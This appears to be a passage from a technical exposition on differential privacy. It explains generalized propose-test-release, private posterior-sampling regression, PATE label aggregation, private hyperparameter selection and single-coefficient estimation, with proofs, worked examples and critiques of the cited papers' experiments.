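2. **Test.** Compute an upper bound on the data-dependent loss, using an (ε̂, δ̂)-differentially private calculation. The bound may fall below the true loss with probability at most δ′.
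3. **Release.** If the bound is below a budget ε fixed in advance, run the mechanism and publish its output. Otherwise, return ⊥.

If the office measures the loss with the parameter δ, the whole procedure is (ε + ε̂, δ + δ̂ + δ′)-differentially private. The proof compares the outputs on a dataset x with those on a neighbour y, in three cases:

- The test fails on x. The output ⊥ depends only on the test's result, so it has the test's own guarantee, (ε̂, δ̂).
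- The test passes although the loss on x exceeds ε. This has probability at most δ′, so adding δ′ covers anything the office then releases.
- The test passes and the loss on x is at most ε. The mechanism's outputs on x and y then agree to within (ε, δ). Composition with the test gives (ε + ε̂, δ + δ̂).

The loss on x is either above ε or not, so each comparison needs only one of δ and δ′. The stated guarantee is therefore slightly looser than necessary, and δ̂ plus the larger of δ and δ′ would be enough.

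The classic algorithm is a special case. Its mechanism adds Laplace noise of scale β/ε to f(x), so the loss exceeds ε exactly when the local sensitivity exceeds β. Writing 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, its test is

T(x) = 1 if D(x) + Z > ln(1/δ)/ε, and 0 otherwise,

where D(x) is the stability score and Z is Laplace noise of scale 1/ε. Redberg and colleagues print the 0 and the 1 the other way round, which would make the algorithm answer only when it should abstain. With the test the right way round, ε̂ = ε and δ′ = δ, while the other two δ terms are 0. This gives the familiar (2ε, δ).

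The general version does not need a stability score, so the office may not have to search through nearby datasets. It can privately estimate either each quantity that determines the loss, as in the regression below, or the loss as a whole, as in the voting example after it.

### Regression by posterior sampling

Suppose an office scales its records so that each list of explanatory values has length at most 1 and each outcome lies between −1 and 1. The loss of posterior sampling then depends on three features of the data:

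- The smallest eigenvalue of XᵀX measures how much the data reveal about the combination of coefficients they determine least well.
- The solution size, ‖θ*‖, is the length of the list of coefficients that fits best under the penalty λ.
- The Lipschitz constant L limits how quickly one record's error term can change as the coefficients change. Here it is 1 + ‖θ*‖.

Let Λ be λ plus the smallest eigenvalue. The data-dependent loss is at most

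L · √(γ · ln(2/δ)/Λ) + γL²/(2(Λ + 1)) + (1 + ln(2/δ))/(2Λ).

With L = 2, γ = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the loss is 0.50 if Λ = 1000 and 1.68 if Λ = 100. To reduce the loss to 0.50 in the less informative dataset, the office would have to lower γ to 0.3. The lower γ and smaller Λ together raise the standard deviation of the draw in its least certain direction from 0.016 to 0.18.

The office uses a quarter of its total ε to estimate the smallest eigenvalue. Replacing one record moves this eigenvalue by at most 1, so the office can add Gaussian noise and subtract a margin that makes the result very likely to be an underestimate. With a total ε of 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, a margin of about 120 is enough, and the office would estimate a true value of 1000 as about 880. It uses another quarter of ε to overestimate ln(1 + ‖θ*‖), which also gives L. These estimates give an upper bound on the loss for any γ, and the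 remaining half of ε is the budget for the draw.

Redberg and colleagues' experiments used a version that never abstains. The office proposes only λ, then picks the largest γ that the privacy budget allows. It can't choose λ in the same way, because it would first have to measure the size of the solution, which depends on λ. The problem is worse in logistic regression, where the relevant eigenvalue also depends on λ. For that case, their proof compares a dataset with the same dataset plus one record, so the privacy loss from replacing a record would be larger.

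They tested the method on standard regression datasets from the UCI repository, with 30 candidate values of λ. It had lower error than three alternatives: adding noise to the penalised solution, posterior sampling with worst-case parameters, and an adaptive sampler that minimises an estimate of its own error. Part of the advantage may come from how they chose λ. They picked the candidate that predicted best on a separate validation set, which they treated as public, while the adaptive sampler relied on its error estimate.

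### Labels from 400 models

Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles (PATE) works like the hospital's labelling scheme described earlier: "teacher" models vote on public examples, and a "student" model learns from the labels. Papernot, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable Private Learning with PATE*, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each vote count and release the label with the highest noisy count. In Rényi differential privacy, each label has a loss of at most α/σ² at order α, whatever the votes are. When the teachers agree, the actual loss can be much smaller. With 400 teachers, two possible labels and σ = 40, for example:

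| Votes | Chance that noise changes the winner | Bound on the loss at order 43 |
|---|---|---|
| 350 to 50 | 6 in 100 million | below 0.0001 |
| 225 to 175 | 19% | 0.027, the worst-case value |

These reductions add up over thousands of labels. In one experiment on images of printed characters, advanced composition gave a total ε of 10.14, while the data-dependent analysis gave 0.84.

However, the smaller figure applies only to the votes the teachers actually cast. It also depends on private data, and *Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data* (2016), which introduced PATE, warned that it "should not be revealed". Papernot and colleagues therefore add noise to the figure, based on the smooth sensitivity of the loss, before publishing it.

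This protects the published figure, but the labels still have only their worst-case guarantee. If the teachers had disagreed, the office would have released the labels anyway and announced a higher loss. The noisy figure can also fall below the true loss.

Redberg and colleagues repair this by making the release of the labels depend on a test:

1. Compute all the noisy labels, but do not release them yet.
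2. Compute the data-dependent Rényi loss of the whole set of labels, and the smooth sensitivity of that loss.
3. Compute a private upper bound on the smooth sensitivity. This is possible because its logarithm changes by only a small, known amount between neighbours.
4. Add noise and a safety margin to the loss, so that the result is an upper bound with probability at least 1 − δ/2.
5. Convert this bound to an ordinary ε. If it is within a budget ε′ fixed in advance, release the labels and train the student. Otherwise, return ⊥.

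The procedure is (ε′ + ε̂, δ)-differentially private on every dataset, where ε̂ is the privacy parameter of the test. If the teachers disagree too much, the office now withholds the labels.

Redberg and colleagues tested this by dividing the MNIST training images among 400 teachers, about 150 images each. The teachers then labelled 200 test images, which stood in for public data. The leading label on every image had more than 150 votes in the high-consensus setting and fewer in the low-consensus setting. In each comparison, the methods used the same noise on the votes, and so gave the same labels, and were compared only on privacy loss.

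With high consensus, the data-dependent loss was below the worst-case bound over a wide range of noise levels, and the tested version's loss lay between the two. With low consensus, the tested version did well only when the vote noise was small. More noise steadily lowers the worst-case bound but barely changes the data-dependent loss, so there is less to gain from using the latter. The test itself also adds about 0.58 to ε at the settings used.

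The term "high-consensus" overstates the agreement, since 150 votes out of 400 is well short of a majority. The researchers also sorted the images by looking at the private votes, which a real office could not do without further privacy loss. Papernot and colleagues screen the images privately by comparing a noisy version of the leading count with a threshold and discarding images that fall short. This avoids many of the labels that would cause the most privacy loss, but the total loss still depends on the data.

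### Choosing among many proposals

Like the classic method, Generalized PTR needs a good proposal. If an office runs the procedure once for each of k proposals, basic composition multiplies the privacy loss by k. Redberg and colleagues avoid this with a method from *Private Selection from Private Candidates* (Liu and Talwar, 2018). The office repeatedly picks a proposal at random, runs the whole test and release, and scores the output on public data. After each run, it stops with probability τ. When it stops, it publishes only the highest-scoring output.

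If each run satisfies pure differential privacy with parameter ε, the published output has a total cost of 3ε, no matter how many proposals there are. To prove this, take any output o and assume there are no tied scores. Let p be the probability that a single run produces o, let p₀ be the probability that it produces something with a higher score, and let p₁ = p₀ + p. After j runs, o is the best output with probability (1 − p₀)^j − (1 − p₁)^j. Averaging over the random number of runs gives

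τp / [ (τ + (1 − τ)p₀) · (τ + (1 − τ)p₁) ].

Changing one record changes each of p, p₀ and p₁ by a factor of at most e^ε, so the whole expression changes by a factor of at most e^(3ε).

Propose-test-release needs a positive δ, which makes the method more expensive. If each run is (ε, δ)-differentially private and the office stops after at most T = ln(1/δ₂)/τ runs, the total is

(3ε + 3√(2δ), T√(2δ) + δ₂).

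The square root is a heavy penalty when δ is small. Redberg and colleagues suggest τ = 1/(10k), which for 30 proposals means about 300 runs on average and a limit of about 4,350. To keep the total δ at 10⁻⁶, each run needs a δ of about 7 × 10⁻²¹, which raises the threshold in the classic test with ε = 1 from 13 records to 46. The office also has a 9% chance of never trying the best proposal.

For a single median, one run of the classic algorithm uses 2ε, so random selection uses about 6ε, while a cascade of k attempts uses (k + 1)ε. Random selection therefore uses less ε only when there are more than five proposals. For the 101 incomes and 11 proposals considered earlier, with a total ε of 2, the threshold would be about 131 records. Only the worst-case bound of 1000 would normally pass, with noise of scale 3000, which is half the noise of the cascade but six times that of the plain Laplace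 mechanism.

Random selection is more useful when a dataset is large and the proposals differ in ways that affect both accuracy and privacy. Liu and Talwar's method requires every candidate to have the same privacy guarantee. Generalized PTR can enforce this guarantee by refusing any candidate whose privacy loss exceeds the budget.

Later work refined the selection step. *Hyperparameter Tuning with Renyi Differential Privacy* (2021) analyses several distributions for the number of runs, and *Revisiting Differentially Private Hyper-parameter Tuning* (2024) notes that one of them improves on 3ε in some settings. But *Privacy-Computation trade-offs in Private Repetition and Metaselection* (2024) proves that keeping the privacy loss to a small multiple of ε requires many runs if the chance of a poor result must be very low.

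*Private Hyperparameter Tuning with Ex-Post Guarantee* (2025) lets candidates have different privacy budgets and skips those with larger budgets more often. *Near-Optimal Generalized Private Testing* (2026) finds that this method works well for picking the best candidate, but that it becomes less accurate at testing candidates against a threshold as the number of candidates grows.

### Estimating a single coefficient

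Researchers often want just one number from a regression, such as the effect of schooling on income. Asi, Duchi and Talwar (2025), in *On Privately Estimating a Single Parameter*, designed a "test and release" scheme for this. A mechanism M₀ privately measures some statistic of the data. If its output falls in an acceptance set, the office runs another mechanism, M₁, and publishes the result. Otherwise, it returns ⊥. The scheme rests on two assumptions:

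- There is a set of good values for the statistic. If the true value is good, the outputs of M₁ on the dataset and on any neighbour agree to within (ε, δ).
- If the true value is not good, the output of M₀ falls in the acceptance set with probability at most δ₀.

If M₀ is (ε₀, δ₀)-differentially private, the whole scheme is (ε₀ + ε, e^ε₀ · δ₀ + δ)-differentially private. Apart from the small factor e^ε₀, this is close to Redberg and colleagues' guarantee.

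For the regressions that Asi and colleagues study, the statistic is the curvature of the average error around the best fit, in its flattest direction. If this curvature is high, one record cannot move the coefficients far. The office measures the curvature by counting how many replacements it would take before the method could no longer guarantee any, and this count behaves like a stability score.

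Suppose the curvature is 0.2 and each replacement can lower it by at most 0.002, so the count is 100. With ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the office adds Laplace noise of scale 1, subtracts 13.12 and converts the result back to a curvature. It can then certify a curvature of about 0.17. In the actual method, the maximum drop per replacement grows as the curvature falls.

To publish one coefficient, the office also needs an upper limit on the curvature in the steepest direction. With both limits, it can check that the right amount of noise is nearly the same on neighbouring datasets. For ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the check allows the noise variance to differ by about 8%. If the check succeeds, the office can set the noise according to the coefficient's local sensitivity on the actual data, without proposing a bound β. The three private steps together are (3ε, (1 + e^ε + e^(2ε))δ)-differentially private.

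With enough records, the error is within a constant factor of the best that any private method can achieve. But this can require many records. In simulations with ε = 1, the method could not certify any curvature with 160 or fewer records per variable.

Asi and colleagues also used census survey data from California and Michigan to predict whether a person earned more than $40,000, with a 17-coefficient model. They compared their method with objective perturbation, which adds a random term to the function that the regression minimises. When their test could not certify any curvature, they fell back on objective perturbation with half the privacy budget. Their method's error dropped sharply at around 400,000 records. The experiments used ε = 2, 4 and 8, and even ε = 2 lets one record change a probability by a factor of about 7.

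### A new analysis for every use

Testing the privacy loss requires a formula for it, so Redberg and colleagues ask whether they have merely exchanged the problem of designing an adaptive algorithm for the problem of analysing its loss. They reply that the classic method has the same limitation, since it needs a way to compute the stability score for each new query. They add that the data-dependent loss is often easier to find than the local sensitivity. A standard privacy proof usually bounds the loss on one pair of datasets and then takes the maximum over all datasets, so one can stop before the last step.

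This is convincing for the Laplace mechanism, where the loss takes one line to derive. It also works for publishing the main directions in which data vary, where the loss follows almost immediately from an existing sensitivity bound. But after deriving a formula for the loss, the office must also estimate the loss privately. For PATE, Papernot and colleagues needed three algorithms and a list of eight conditions to compute the smooth sensitivity of the loss. The formula can also be wrong even for a simple mechanism, as it was for the noisy vote, and if it understates the loss, the test can pass datasets that it should reject.
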